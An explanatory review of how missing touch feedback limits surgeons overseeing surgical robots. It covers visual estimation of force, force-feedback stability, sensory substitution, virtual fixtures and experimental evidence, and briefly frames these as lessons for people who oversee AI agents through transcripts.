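# What human overseers miss when they lack a sense the task needs: evidence from robotic surgery and AI agents

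## How a missing sense can hide harm

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon sits at a console, watches video from inside the patient and moves hand controls, and a robot copies those motions with small instruments. The most widely used system is the da Vinci, which Intuitive Surgical created in 2000. *Role of haptic feedback technologies and novel engineering developments for surgical training* (Laga Boul-Atarass, Rubio Manzanares Dorado and colleagues, 2025) cites a rise in the robotic share of surgery from 1.8% in 2012 to 15% in 2020. The robot filters out hand tremor, and its jointed instruments bend like a wrist inside openings too small for a hand, but for most of its history it has left surgeons without a sense of touch. Researchers have studied that loss for decades, so robotic surgery is a useful example of a wider problem, which is that people who must prevent harm while working through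 a screen can act only on the information it gives them.

When a surgeon closes a wound with such a robot, they pull the thread to draw the edges together. The video shows thread, instrument and tissue in fine detail, but no force reaches the surgeon's hand, which feels the same whether the thread is slack or about to snap. In open surgery, according to *Visual Haptic Feedback for Training of Robotic Suturing*, the fingertips sensed the tension on thread and tissue. Martell, Elmer and colleagues (2011) explain in *Visual Measurement of Suture Strain for Robotic Surgery* that too much tension can break the thread or the tissue, while too little can let the knot fail. The damage may also stay hidden at first, because a weakened thread can hold until the operation is over and then give way. In *Vision-Based Suture Tensile Force Estimation in Robotic Surgery*, Jung, Kwak and Lim (2020) name bleeding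 from a rejoined blood vessel and peritonitis after a bowel repair as possible results.

An *overseer* is a person responsible for noticing and stopping harm by a machine, whether or not that person also steers it. A *feedback channel* is a route by which information about the task reaches the overseer, such as video, force at the hand or a text log. *Haptic feedback* is information that arrives by touch. *Tactile Feedback in Robot‐Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Colan, Davila and Hasegawa, 2024) divides it into two parts according to the receptors involved. Those in the joints and muscles register position and force, and those in the skin register texture, temperature and the spread of pressure. In ordinary keyhole surgery, some force still travels up the shaft of the instrument to the surgeon's hand, but a robot breaks that mechanical link.

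Engineers can restore part of the surgeon's missing sense of touch. With *force feedback*, motors in the hand controls reproduce the push and pull at the instrument tip, as on the fifth-generation da Vinci described in *Bimodal Tactile Tomography with Bayesian Sequential Palpation*. *Sensory substitution* sends the information through a different sense, for instance by showing force as a coloured bar or a tone. A surgeon with neither must rely on *visual estimation of force*, judging the pull by its visible effect on the tissue.

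### When sight can replace touch

How well that works depends on stiffness. To a first approximation tissue and thread behave like springs:

force = stiffness × stretch

In an example with invented numbers, the smallest stretch a surgeon can see is 0.5 mm, and damage begins at 2 newtons (N), about the weight of 200 grams. Soft tissue with a stiffness of 0.2 N/mm stretches 10 mm before it reaches 2 N. The surgeon sees it move at 0.1 N, a twentieth of the damaging force, and has plenty of time to ease off. A taut thread with a stiffness of 5 N/mm reaches 2 N after stretching only 0.4 mm. By the time the surgeon can see it stretch, the force is 2.5 N and the damage has begun. The same happens with anything stiffer than 4 N/mm (2 N ÷ 0.5 mm). Sight can therefore replace touch only where force has a visible effect early enough to act on.

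The force in the thread example is about right, since Jung and colleagues give a reference strength of 2.37 N for a fine silk thread. The stretch is realistic only for the last short piece of thread between instrument and knot. According to Martell and colleagues, most common surgical threads stretch by more than 20% before they fail, so a free length of 20 mm would lengthen by at least 4 mm, which anyone would notice. At 20%, the stretch is less than half a millimetre only when the free length is under 2.5 mm. Viewing angle also matters, because a flat image shows only the part of the stretch that lies across the line of sight. If the thread points 60 degrees out of the image plane, half the movement disappears and the critical length doubles to 5 mm. Metal fits the stiff spring model better than thread does. *Current Limitations of Surgical Robotics in Reconstructive Plastic Microsurgery*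 contrasts soft tissue, which visibly deforms, with rigid instruments, which do not, and cites clinical studies in which surgeons bent needles while passing them between two robotic arms.

Even when tissue visibly stretches, an observer can misjudge the force, because different forces can produce the same picture. In *Optical force estimation for interactions between tool and soft tissues*, Neidhardt, Mieling and colleagues (2023) pressed a probe into seven gelatin gels of increasing stiffness while an optical scanner recorded the deformation. The surface moved by a similar amount in all of them, but the forces differed greatly. The softest gel deformed by about 26 pixels per newton and the two stiffest by fewer than 4. The team then trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to estimate force from the scans. A network trained on soft gel underestimated the force on stiff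 gel, and one trained on stiff gel overestimated the force on soft gel.

Living tissue varies enough for this to matter. Neidhardt and colleagues quote an elastic modulus, a measure of a material's stiffness, of about 18 kilopascals for healthy heart muscle and 55 for scarred heart muscle. With the invented figures, a 5 mm stretch would mean a safe 1 N in the soft tissue but a harmful 3 N in tissue three times as stiff. When the team tested its networks on chicken hearts, the better of the two that used only deformation had a typical error of about 130 millinewtons. Adding a separate measurement of stiffness brought the best result down to 51. The networks without that measurement still followed the rise and fall of the force quite closely, but they got its size wrong.

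The experiment by Jung and colleagues is compatible with this result, although their network estimated the tension in a thread accurately from ordinary camera images and the position of the instrument. Its typical error was only 0.08 N on pulls of up to about 3 N. It did slightly worse partway through a stitch, where the skin deforms less clearly; on the stiffer of two artificial skins, the largest error grew from 0.33 to 0.45 N. But the test used the same two skins as the training and changed only the camera angle, so the network was never tested on a material of unknown stiffness. A viewer who already knows the material can judge force from video much better than one who doesn't. An experienced surgeon has such knowledge from earlier operations, though scarring or disease can make it wrong for the current patient.

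Trute, Alijani and Erden (2024), in *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery*, point out that the instrument blocks the camera's view of the spot where it touches the tissue. They suggest that a sideways pull is easier to judge than a grip, since squeezing may not move anything across the picture. Grip does sometimes show, as when bowel turns a lighter red where a grasper cuts off its blood supply. Pulling changes how tissue reflects light, turning round highlights into a sharp white line along the stretched edge. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers numbed people's hands with anaesthetic. The participants could still handle objects without letting them slip, but they gripped harder, which an observer checking only for dropped objects would have missed.

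### Missing, unnoticed or misread

Suppose the stitch tears the tissue. Perhaps the force on the tissue caused no visible change on the screen before the tear. Perhaps the tissue turned pale at the edge of the picture while the surgeon was watching the needle. Or perhaps the surgeon saw the pale patch and mistook it for a lighting effect. Only in the first case was the signal *structurally missing*, meaning that no channel carried it, so no amount of attention would have revealed it. Telling the surgeon to watch more closely might help in the second case.

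Anaesthesia offers real cases of each kind. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) examined 200 reports hospital staff had sent to a German incident database. They sorted the reports with a scheme by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which separates errors in perceiving information, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The scheme lists unavailable data, data that are hard to detect, failure to monitor and misperception as separate perception errors.

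One team moved a patient between rooms without a monitor because the operating room had none for transport and fetching one took time. The first blood pressure reading after the move was 60 mmHg systolic, which is dangerously low. In another report, staff had programmed a pump for one drug, propofol, but it was running with a different one, remifentanil. The pump displayed the word propofol in small type, and the staff took hours to notice the mismatch. In a third case, an anaesthesiologist believed a syringe contained remifentanil, but it held only saline. The team could see the patient's pulse and blood pressure climbing but misread the cause. They tried to deepen the anaesthesia, without success, and learned the reason only when the nurse who had prepared the syringe came back and asked whether anyone had added the drug.

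These kinds are harder to separate than the cases suggest. Schulz and colleagues classed the unmonitored transfer as a failure to monitor, presumably because someone could have fetched a device. But it was also a case of a missing signal, because an earlier choice about equipment left staff without one during the journey. Their two reviewers, working separately, agreed on the level of the error in only 67% of cases. They attributed 38% of the reports to perception, 31.5% to understanding and 12% to prediction, but perception covers both absent and overlooked information, so we can't tell from these figures how often a signal was unavailable rather than overlooked. Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how common any error is, partly because people can't report errors they never discovered.

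Video can contain a signal that a person can't see. Software written by Martell and colleagues tracked marks on a thread and could detect a stretch of 0.5% while both marks moved. On a 20 mm length that is a tenth of a millimetre, well below the half millimetre assumed above. A surgeon's unaided eye would miss such a stretch, but an engineer could recover it from ordinary video without adding a sensor to the instrument. Surgeons can still misread a measurement once it is displayed. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* reports that the newest surgical robots can show force readings at the console, but that surgeons often struggle to work out what the number means for the tissue.

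### Operators and overseers

The surgeon pulling the thread is both an overseer and an *operator*, a person who directly steers the machine. Most robotic surgery combines the two roles. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023, and 42 of them, including the da Vinci, worked under the surgeon's continuous control. In some other procedures, the surgeon oversees without steering. In bone surgery, a robot named TSolution One mills the bone by itself according to a plan while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) adds the example of laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser then makes the cuts in a programmed sequence.

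When autopilots began to turn pilots into monitors, aviation researchers studied whether it matters if a person steers or only watches. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, had five student pilots either follow a moving target with a cursor or watch an autopilot do it. At unpredictable moments the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed. They reacted faster when they were steering. The analysis suggested that, while steering, they could use information from their own hands, which had to move differently once the system changed, as well as the display they relied on when watching.

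The students were faster as controllers but missed more changes. Without a second task to distract them, they caught about 48% of the changes as controllers and about 69% as watchers, on average across individual scores. Watchers also raised slightly more false alarms, and the gap in accuracy was small on a measure that corrects for readiness to respond. Wickens and Kessel suggest that steering might hide a fault because an operator who adapts well to a change removes the visible error that would have revealed it. Earlier studies had also produced conflicting results. In one, watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change. In another, a simulated landing, watchers were quicker and missed less, which the experimenter attributed largely to the controllers' extra work of steering. A study of five students can't settle the conflict, but the review *Lessons Lost* describes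 a five-year series of experiments by the same researchers in which watchers were generally slower.

Results from surgery therefore need an argument before they apply to supervision. A surgeon at a console without force feedback still knows where their hands are and what movement they just commanded. That knowledge carries information about force. When Jung and colleagues gave their network the instrument's position as well as the image, its typical error fell from 0.10 to 0.08 N. The surgeon can also test a doubtful stitch by pulling a little and watching what happens. Someone who only watches lacks that knowledge and can't test the stitch, so proof that surgeons manage well by sight would not show that supervisors can. However, a supervisor doesn't have to steer and may have more attention to spare.

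An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands or using websites. Its overseer often works from a *transcript*, a text record of the agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to other programs) and the results. The transcript may omit effects that the actions had elsewhere.

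## What surgeons and engineers propose when touch is missing

Surgeons and engineers disagree about what to do when a robot removes the surgeon's sense of touch. Some think sight and practice make up for the loss. Others want to restore the feeling of force with motors, or to convey the force through a display, a tone or a vibration. Another proposal is to have the machine enforce limits itself, so that safety depends less on what the surgeon senses. These proposals can be combined, and the newest da Vinci uses more than one, but their supporters differ on how much the missing signal matters and what would count as replacing it.

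### Relying on sight and practice

Surgeons who have operated by hand can roughly judge force by sight, because they have watched thread straighten and bowel change colour and shape in a grasper while feeling the pull. Hagen, Meehan and colleagues (2008), in *Visual clues act as a substitute for haptic feedback in robotic surgery*, argue that these memories carry over to the robot. With experience, surgeons who see taut tissue seem to feel the pull they remember, although the robot passes no force to their hands. The researchers suggest that the brain learns this link through a kind of conditioning, and conclude that robots don't need a haptic feedback device, given what it would cost.

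Their evidence is a survey of 52 people. Thirty-four were using a da Vinci for the first time, on practice tasks such as placing a rubber ring over pegs and tying a double knot. Eight were keyhole surgeons on their first few robotic operations, and ten were experts with 150 to 650 robotic cases each. Half of the first-time users and all ten experts said they perceived haptic feedback, although the robot gave none. First-time users rated how much they missed touch at an average of 6.5 out of 10, and experts at 4. The experts recalled that it was 7.2 when they started. They reported one complication from the lack of touch in 2,350 procedures, a perforated gallbladder.

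The survey is fair evidence that experienced surgeons miss touch less, but it didn't measure forces, so it can't show whether surgeons who feel a force judge it correctly. Half of the first-time users had the sensation within an hour, and students and residents with no keyhole experience reported it about as often as experienced keyhole surgeons did. This is evidence against the idea that the sensation comes from years of remembered operations, and it suggests that people can have it before they can judge force well. The experts are also a selected group, since surgeons who found the robot unsafe without touch may have stopped using it well before their 150th case. The complication count includes only injuries that the surgeons noticed, remembered and blamed on missing touch.

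Meccariello and colleagues measured performance instead, in a test that Wong and Crowe (2023) describe in *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery*. Twenty-five surgeons used a da Vinci without haptic feedback to judge the thickness of custom-made membranes and to find a hidden metal clip. Surgeons experienced with the robot took 29 seconds on average, and the others took 71. Among the experts, 67% placed the clip in the correct quadrant of the membrane, compared with 37% of the non-experts. A random guess would be right 25% of the time, so the non-experts did little better than chance. The experts were evidently getting some information from the image, though a third of them still chose the wrong quadrant. They may have been more perceptive to begin with, so the test can't show that practice produced the skill.

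Wong and Crowe note that software for estimating force from video can use more than the look of the tissue. It can also use the instrument's path and speed and whether its jaws are closed, all of which a surgeon can see. But the same review cites a study of 66 surgeons in which between 2% and 14%, depending on the test, had reduced or no stereo vision. Those surgeons get less from the robot's three-dimensional image, and this disadvantage matters most when they pull towards or away from the camera.

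If the skill comes from practice, hospitals could teach it deliberately, but Trute and colleagues found little sign that they do. In one study they review, researchers recorded a senior surgeon teaching a trainee during real keyhole operations. The senior surgeon's visual descriptions, such as calling a diseased gallbladder wall "marbled", helped the trainee identify tissue but didn't indicate how hard to pull it. Trute and colleagues also found no research on exactly how different tissues change colour under tension. Surgeons therefore seem to learn the visible signs of force largely on their own.

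Practice makes surgeons better at reading the camera image, so it can't help with short taut threads or metal instruments, which may show no visible sign of a damaging force. Hagen and colleagues also note that an instrument outside the camera's view can injure the patient without the surgeon knowing, and they say surgeons should never operate the robot without visual control. Their own argument therefore supports adding touch in any operation where the camera can't cover every instrument.

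### Restoring touch

The most direct response is force feedback. Okamura (2009), in *Haptic Feedback in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery*, describes its goal as "transparency", which means that surgeons feel as if their own hands were touching the patient. Force feedback works as a loop:

1. The surgeon moves a hand control, and the robot moves the instrument to match, often over a shorter distance.
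2. The instrument pushes or pulls on the tissue, and a sensor near its tip measures the force.
3. A computer filters out noise and multiplies the measured force by a scaling factor.
4. Motors in the hand control push on the surgeon's hand with the scaled force.
5. The hand gives way slightly, which changes the position the robot copies, and the cycle repeats.

Abayazid (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*, writes the scaling as

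force on the hand = *k* × force at the tip

With *k* = 2, a pull of 1 N on a thread feels like 2 N. A larger *k* makes faint forces easier to notice. The loop must update at least 1,000 times a second for the force to feel realistic, whereas about 60 images a second are enough for comfortable video.

The force is hard to measure because the sensor must fit in an instrument a few millimetres wide and survive repeated steam sterilisation at about 134 °C. Some engineers do without a force sensor and estimate the force from the gap between where the hand control sends the instrument and where the instrument is. Tissue that resists makes the instrument lag, but so do friction and inertia inside the robot, and Okamura says these effects often mask the small forces of contact with the patient. Most hand controls also lack motors for some of the seven ways a dexterous instrument can move, counting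 rotation and grip, so the surgeon feels some forces and misses others.

### Why force feedback can oscillate

A loop of this kind can also start to shake. The force moves the hand, the hand moves the instrument, and the instrument's movement changes the force. If the force arrives late, it pushes the hand according to where the instrument was a moment ago.

A simplified example shows what happens. Suppose the surgeon is pressing on tissue, and there is a depth at which the push of the hand and the push of the motors balance. The hand is 1 mm too deep, and the motors respond after a short delay. Their extra push moves the hand back by the error multiplied by the gain of the loop:

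gain = *k* × stiffness of the tissue ÷ stiffness of the hand's grip

A delayed push moves the hand past the balance point, so after each round the new error is the old one times the gain, in the opposite direction. With a grip stiffness of 1 N/mm, a tissue stiffness of 0.5 N/mm and *k* = 1, the gain is 0.5. The hand goes from 1 mm too deep to 0.5 mm too shallow, then 0.25 mm too deep, and soon settles. If an engineer raises *k* to 3, the gain becomes 1.5, and the error grows from 1 mm to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 mm without the surgeon intending any of this movement. The same thing happens at *k* = 1 if the instrument touches something three times as stiff as this tissue. Force feedback is therefore hardest to keep steady on stiff materials, where sight is also least useful.

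A real hand takes time to move, which helps keep the loop stable. If the motors update every millisecond, the hand has hardly moved before the next correction arrives, so the loop can tolerate a gain well above 1. High gain and long delay are each manageable alone, but together they can make the loop unstable. In a slightly fuller model, where the hand completes almost two-thirds of a movement in 50 milliseconds, a gain of 2 is stable with delays of up to about 60 milliseconds, but a gain of 5 is stable only with delays of up to about 18 milliseconds.

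Abayazid puts the delay at 5 to 100 milliseconds when the signal crosses a communication channel. Delay can matter even when the surgeon is nearby. *Advancements and challenges in robotic surgery* describes a test of a force-feedback system in which computing and communication took less than 1 millisecond, while the mechanical parts took 30 to 40.

Scaling down the gripper's movement lets designers magnify the force more before the system oscillates. In the robotic forceps described in *Pneumatically driven surgical forceps displaying a magnified grasping torque*, the gripper moves only about 35% as far as the handle. In the simple model, that cuts the gain to about 35% of what it would otherwise be, so the designers could magnify the force nearly three times and be no closer to oscillation than if they had scaled neither movement nor force.

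Engineers usually state the safety condition in terms of energy. The device must never give the hand more energy than it took from the hand plus whatever it had stored at the start. In Abayazid's notation, with the speed of the hand control written as *v*, the condition is

E(t) = ∫ F · v dt ≥ −E₀

where E(t) is the net energy the hand has put into the device by time t, F is the force between them and E₀ is the energy stored at the start. A delay breaks this condition because the motors are still pushing with the force of a deep press while the hand is already on its way out. They return more than they received, and the surplus feeds the next swing. Software can keep a running total of the energy and add damping when the total goes wrong, or it can cap the scaling factor. Either way the contact feels softer or more sluggish than the real thing.

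This trade-off is the main technical objection to restoring touch. Okamura explains that perfect transparency would require perfect force sensing, perfect models of the robot and no delay, and that small errors become dangerous as a system gets close to perfect transparency. Designers therefore always give up some realism. How much this matters depends on what the surgeon needs to know. Abayazid cites soft-tissue experiments in which people judged stiffness reliably using systems that were far from perfect, provided the feedback was stable and consistent and preserved the differences between softer and stiffer material.

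### What da Vinci 5 restores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the da Vinci 5 on 14 March 2024. According to the clearance text in Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000, da Vinci Insufflator and Tube Set* (2024), its force-feedback instruments resemble those of the previous model but contain a sensor, and modified hand controls pass the directional forces to the surgeon. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe* puts the sensing rate at about 1,000 times a second, which matches the rate Abayazid gives for realistic force. Surgeons can choose low, medium or high sensitivity, which sets the loop's scaling factor. In September 2026 Intuitive announced that the force instruments had the CE mark, which allows their sale in Europe.

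Earlier robots also had force feedback, although the company calls its technology the first of its kind. The company's FDA submission refers to the force-feedback instruments of one earlier robot, Senhance. Abayazid also describes Saroa, a Japanese robot with force feedback that surgeons have used for chest operations and hysterectomies.

The da Vinci 5 restores only part of touch. Its instruments sense pushing and pulling in three dimensions, but the surgeon can't feel how hard the jaws are gripping and gets no sensation of texture or pressure on the skin. The lack of grip feedback matters because grip force is also hard to judge by eye. The force-sensing instruments are optional, and older instruments fit the robot too, so a surgeon can operate without any force feedback.

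Surgeons in laboratory trials have used less force with the feedback on. But in a study of 53 patients, more of them had to return to hospital with vaginal bleeding than in the surgeons' earlier robotic cases. The clearance therefore came with a label warning surgeons not to use the force-feedback needle driver, which holds the needle for stitching, when they remove a uterus or fibroids. The newer clearance text in Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* (2026) gives the same instruction.

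### Translating force for another sense

Sensory substitution keeps the force sensor but removes the fourth step of the loop, so nothing pushes the surgeon's hand. The instrument moves only when the surgeon decides to move it. In the example above, the gain is zero whatever the delay. A surgeon may still overreact to the display and let go of a thread too quickly, but the machine can't start shaking by itself.

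*Experimental Comparison of Force Feedback vs Tactile Sensory Substitution* (2015) gives this as the main reason to prefer substitution, and says that instability had kept force feedback out of clinical use. Force feedback has since entered clinical use, which weakens that argument. A better argument for substitution is that surgeons may not need to feel force at all. Someone tightening a knot needs to know whether the thread is close to breaking, and they can see that from a bar that turns red. Abayazid takes a similar view of haptics in general, judging a feedback channel by whether its information improves the task and treating physical realism as only one way to achieve that.

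A display also works for overseers who aren't operating the robot. Only the person holding the hand control can feel its motors, but anyone looking at the screen, such as an assistant or a supervising surgeon, can read a bar. Software can record the readings for later review. The da Vinci 5 already shows the force on a speedometer-like dial as well as sending it to the operator's hand.

People may also find a visual signal more convincing than a felt one. Trute and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely on sight when sight and touch disagree about how soft an object is. If that holds in the operating room, a surgeon who feels a strong pull through force feedback might discount it because the tissue looks relaxed, but might be less likely to discount a force shown on a display. However, a bar on a display is an abstract symbol and doesn't change how the tissue looks, so this evidence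 supports the idea only indirectly.

Visual force cues add work for sight, which is already the surgeon's busiest sense. Abayazid draws on the theory that each sense has its own share of attention, so conveying force through touch leaves sight free for navigation and planning. Okamura advises designers to keep force graphics from distracting surgeons from the patient, and expects sensory substitution to take longer to learn because it is unnatural. A surgeon must learn what a half-full bar means for a particular tissue, whereas a pull on the hand feels familiar.

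Sound and vibration don't add to the crowded screen, but they convey less information. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Effects of vibrotactile feedback on residents learning robot assisted surgery* describes VerroTouch, a system that picks up vibrations with accelerometers on the robot's arms and plays them to the surgeon's hands. Instruments vibrate when they bump into something, but not when they pull steadily. VerroTouch could therefore reveal an unexpected collision, even outside the camera's view, but would give no signal while a surgeon held a thread just below its breaking point. Abayazid recommends vibration mainly for events such as first contact, a puncture or a crossed threshold, and warns that strong cues can distract and tire the user.

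When motors push back, they also slow the surgeon's hand before the surgeon has noticed anything. No translated signal does this. A bar, for example, only informs the surgeon, who then has to act. Okamura argues that physical resistance helps surgeons make the correct movement, and expects direct force feedback to outperform graphics partly for that reason.

Skin stretch is a compromise between force feedback and a visual bar. A small device drags or presses the skin of the fingertip to match the force on the instrument, as if the finger itself were pulling. In a test described in the 2015 paper, novices used it to judge the tension of simulated sutures, with and without force feedback. It feels closer to natural touch than a bar does, and because the device doesn't push the hand, it avoids the unstable loop that force feedback can create. For the same reason, it can't hold back a hand that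 is about to pull too hard.

### Letting the machine set limits

The remaining proposal, the *virtual fixture*, relies least on the surgeon's senses. It is a software-defined boundary at which the robot resists or warns the operator. Okamura gives the example of a virtual wall that keeps the instruments from touching a delicate structure. The robot needs no force sensor for this because it only compares the instrument's position with the wall's. The wall also works when the surgeon is looking elsewhere or the instrument has left the camera's view, which covers one of the gaps that Hagen and colleagues admit.

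Walls of this kind can guide as well as block. Abayazid describes "virtual rails" that resist when the surgeon leaves a planned path, with uses in bone drilling, eye surgery and steering catheters through blood vessels. In the simplest version, the computer blends two forces:

combined force = α × surgeon's force + (1 − α) × machine's force

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the surgeon's force gets relative to the software's. Suppose a surgeon pushes towards an artery with 4 N and the software pushes away with 6 N. At α = 0.5, the result is 1 N away from the artery. At α = 0.8, it is 2 N towards it. Setting α high enough for surgeons to override the software in an emergency also lets them override it by mistake.

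A virtual wall also gives way when the surgeon pushes on it, because the software makes it resist like a spring. A spring that is too stiff makes the hand control oscillate, just as stiff tissue does. Abayazid quotes a maximum stiffness of 2 N/mm for the standard version of one commercial hand control, the Virtuose 6D. A surgeon who leaned on a wall of that stiffness with 10 N would push the hand control 5 mm past it. Scaling down the movement would shrink the error at the instrument. An engineer could also place the wall some distance in front of the structure it protects, but the surgeon would then lose access to the tissue in between.

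Software can limit force as well as position. Laga Boul-Atarass and colleagues describe a grasper for keyhole surgery that measures force with an optical fibre and makes the trigger harder to squeeze as the force rises. If the force becomes excessive, the grasper sounds a warning and applies a mechanical brake. A robot could similarly warn a surgeon before a suture breaks.

Such a warning would have to sound well before the thread breaks, because the camera-based estimates by Jung and colleagues were off by as much as 0.45 N. For a silk thread that breaks at 2.37 N, the alarm would have to go off at an estimated 1.9 N. If the pull is rising by 1 N per second and the surgeon takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the threshold falls to about 1.6 N. A lower threshold makes the alarm sound more often during ordinary tightening, which makes surgeons more likely to ignore it.

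Such limits only protect against dangers that someone has specified. An alarm set for silk thread doesn't help if a nurse has loaded a weaker thread, if an instrument has already nicked the thread, or if the tissue tears before the thread would break. The surgeon may also take the alarm's silence as a sign that everything is safe. A wall around an artery protects it only if the artery is where the plan shows it. This approach suits drilling into bone because bone keeps its shape, while bowel and blood vessels shift during an operation. Force feedback and force displays are more general because they convey any strong pull the sensor can measure, including one nobody anticipated, and leave the surgeon to decide what it means.

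### Who benefits, and from what kind of signal

Much of the disagreement is about who benefits from restored touch. If surgeons learn to judge force by sight, restored touch should help beginners most and experts hardly at all. But if some forces leave no visible trace, experts should benefit too, at least with stiff materials. There is early experimental evidence for both views. *Effects of visual force feedback on robot-assisted surgical task performance* (2008) found that novices broke fewer sutures when they were shown a display of force, but that the display made no difference to experienced robotic surgeons. Okamura, however, describes an experiment in which force feedback through the hand controls led both trained surgeons and people with no surgical training to apply less force.

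Those two experiments also used different kinds of feedback, so they can't settle the matter unless we also know whether a translated signal works as well as a felt one. A bar and a motor connected to the same sensor should reduce force equally if only the information matters. If the push on the hand also matters, the motor should do better, especially when the surgeon's attention is elsewhere. A fair comparison would give the same surgeons the same measurement both ways. Without that comparison, a display could fail to help experts because they can already judge the force by sight or because they don't look at the display, and we couldn't tell which.

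## Whether restored touch reduces force and injury

Most experiments on restored touch measure force, because a sensor can record it during a short laboratory task, whereas injuries are rare and may not show until days after an operation. Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023), in *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators*, combined 56 papers in which people did surgical tasks on a robot with and without feedback they could feel. The papers were published from 2013 onwards and had 768 participants in total. The team excluded feedback given through displays or tones. They included only experiments that randomised or balanced the order of the two conditions, because people get better at a task by repeating it.

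To compare experiments with different tasks and units, the team converted each result to *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two groups in units of their standard deviation:

g = J × (mean without feedback − mean with feedback) ÷ standard deviation

J corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate an effect. It equals 1 − 3 ÷ (4 × df − 1), where df is the number of participants minus two when there are two separate groups. With ten people in each group, J is 0.96. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

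Bergholz and colleagues found that feedback reduced average force (g = 0.83) and peak force (g = 0.69) and improved accuracy (g = 1.50), meaning how closely people kept to a target point, path or angle. If forces follow a bell curve, the average-force result means that about 80% of people without feedback use more force than the average person with it. However, about 62% of the variation between the results for average force reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any particular surgeon or task. The table gives the effects on average and peak force combined.

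| Subgroup in Bergholz and colleagues | Groups of participants | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: catheter insertion | 5 | 1.72 | 0.95 to 2.50 |
| Task: suturing | 3 | 0.96 | 0.54 to 1.39 |
| Task: grasping | 29 | 0.88 | 0.59 to 1.17 |
| Task: feeling tissue with the instrument | 7 | 0.70 | 0.35 to 1.04 |
| Task: cutting | 9 | 0.16 | −0.23 to 0.55 |
| People with no surgical training | 23 | 0.98 | 0.65 to 1.31 |
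| Novices (medical training, at most a year's practice) | 13 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.93 |
| Experts in the procedure | 10 | 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Feedback: motors push the hand | 37 | 0.96 | 0.75 to 1.18 |
| Feedback: a device moves against the fingertips | 18 | 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

The paper's text reports g = 0.84 for novices instead of 0.68, but 0.84 is probably an error because only 0.68 is at the midpoint of the published interval.

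The differences between tasks fit the idea that touch helps most when the image is least informative. A surgeon threading a catheter through a blood vessel works from coarse X-ray or MRI images, and a force well below 1 N can puncture the vessel. A surgeon cutting tissue sees the cut open in three dimensions. But the catheter result comes from only five groups, and the catheter and cutting experiments used different robots and participants, so image quality may not fully explain the differences.

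Published studies may also overstate the benefits of restored touch. Bergholz and colleagues excluded 36 papers that reported too little data. They calculated that 9,627 missing studies with no effect would be needed to make the overall results statistically insignificant, but acknowledged that this measure has limits. It tests whether the effect could be zero and gives little indication of whether the published effects are too large.

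### A randomised trial with beginners

Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024), in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, tested the da Vinci 5's force feedback with 29 surgeons who had done fewer than 50 robotic operations in the previous five years. Each surgeon did seven stitching exercises, on artificial models, pig bladder and pig aorta, in each of four rounds. Everyone worked without feedback in the first round. For the other three, 15 randomly chosen surgeons had feedback on the medium setting and 14 continued without it.

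The surgeons with feedback used an average force of 1.96 N, compared with 2.53 N for the others, and made 0.44 errors per exercise instead of 0.88. The clearest reductions among the seven kinds of error were in broken and frayed threads, the errors one would expect from pulling too hard.

The result for force is weaker than it looks because the groups differed before anyone had feedback. In the first round, the surgeons who would later receive feedback averaged 2.28 N and the others 2.73 N, a gap of 0.45 N that makes up most of the final 0.57 N gap. Compared with their own first round, the feedback group used 14% less force and the other group 7% less, so feedback may account for only about half of the feedback group's improvement.

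The error counts are better evidence, since the groups showed no significant difference in errors at the start. But the coordinators counted errors live, and nobody checked whether a second person would have counted the same ones. Three independent raters judged that the feedback group caused less tissue trauma, scoring it 3.75 against 3.03. Avoiding trauma was one of six skills they rated, and the result (p = 0.012) would miss the usual threshold after a correction for six comparisons. The team also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and give smaller p-values when scores improve.

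### The dispute over experts

The meta-analysis's estimate for experts supports the surgeons who say that practice makes up for missing touch. With only ten groups, Bergholz and colleagues couldn't rule out either no effect or a moderate one (the interval was −0.18 to 0.47). But that whole interval lies below the one for people with no surgical training, so the small sample doesn't explain why experts gained less in these experiments.

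Experts may have gained less partly because of the tasks and devices they were tested with. The ten expert groups came from six papers. Three of those papers tested fingertip devices, which generally had weak effects on force, and three included cutting, where feedback made almost no difference to anyone. Only Díez and colleagues (2019) avoided both, testing experts on a grasping task with motors that pushed the hand. Bergholz and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that even very experienced surgeons benefit. They had too few experiments to separate the effects of task and device, and didn't test whether either explained the low figure for experts.

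A later laboratory study, *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. Twenty-eight surgeons used the da Vinci 5's force-feedback instruments to hold tissue aside, dissect and stitch. With the feedback on high, their maximum force fell by 36% when holding tissue, 41% when dissecting and 55% when stitching. The surgeons who had done over 200 robotic operations, more than half of the group, reduced both average and maximum force on all three tasks. Across all 28 surgeons, the fall in average force works out at a g of roughly 0.8 to 1.1, depending on the task, close to the overall result of the meta-analysis.

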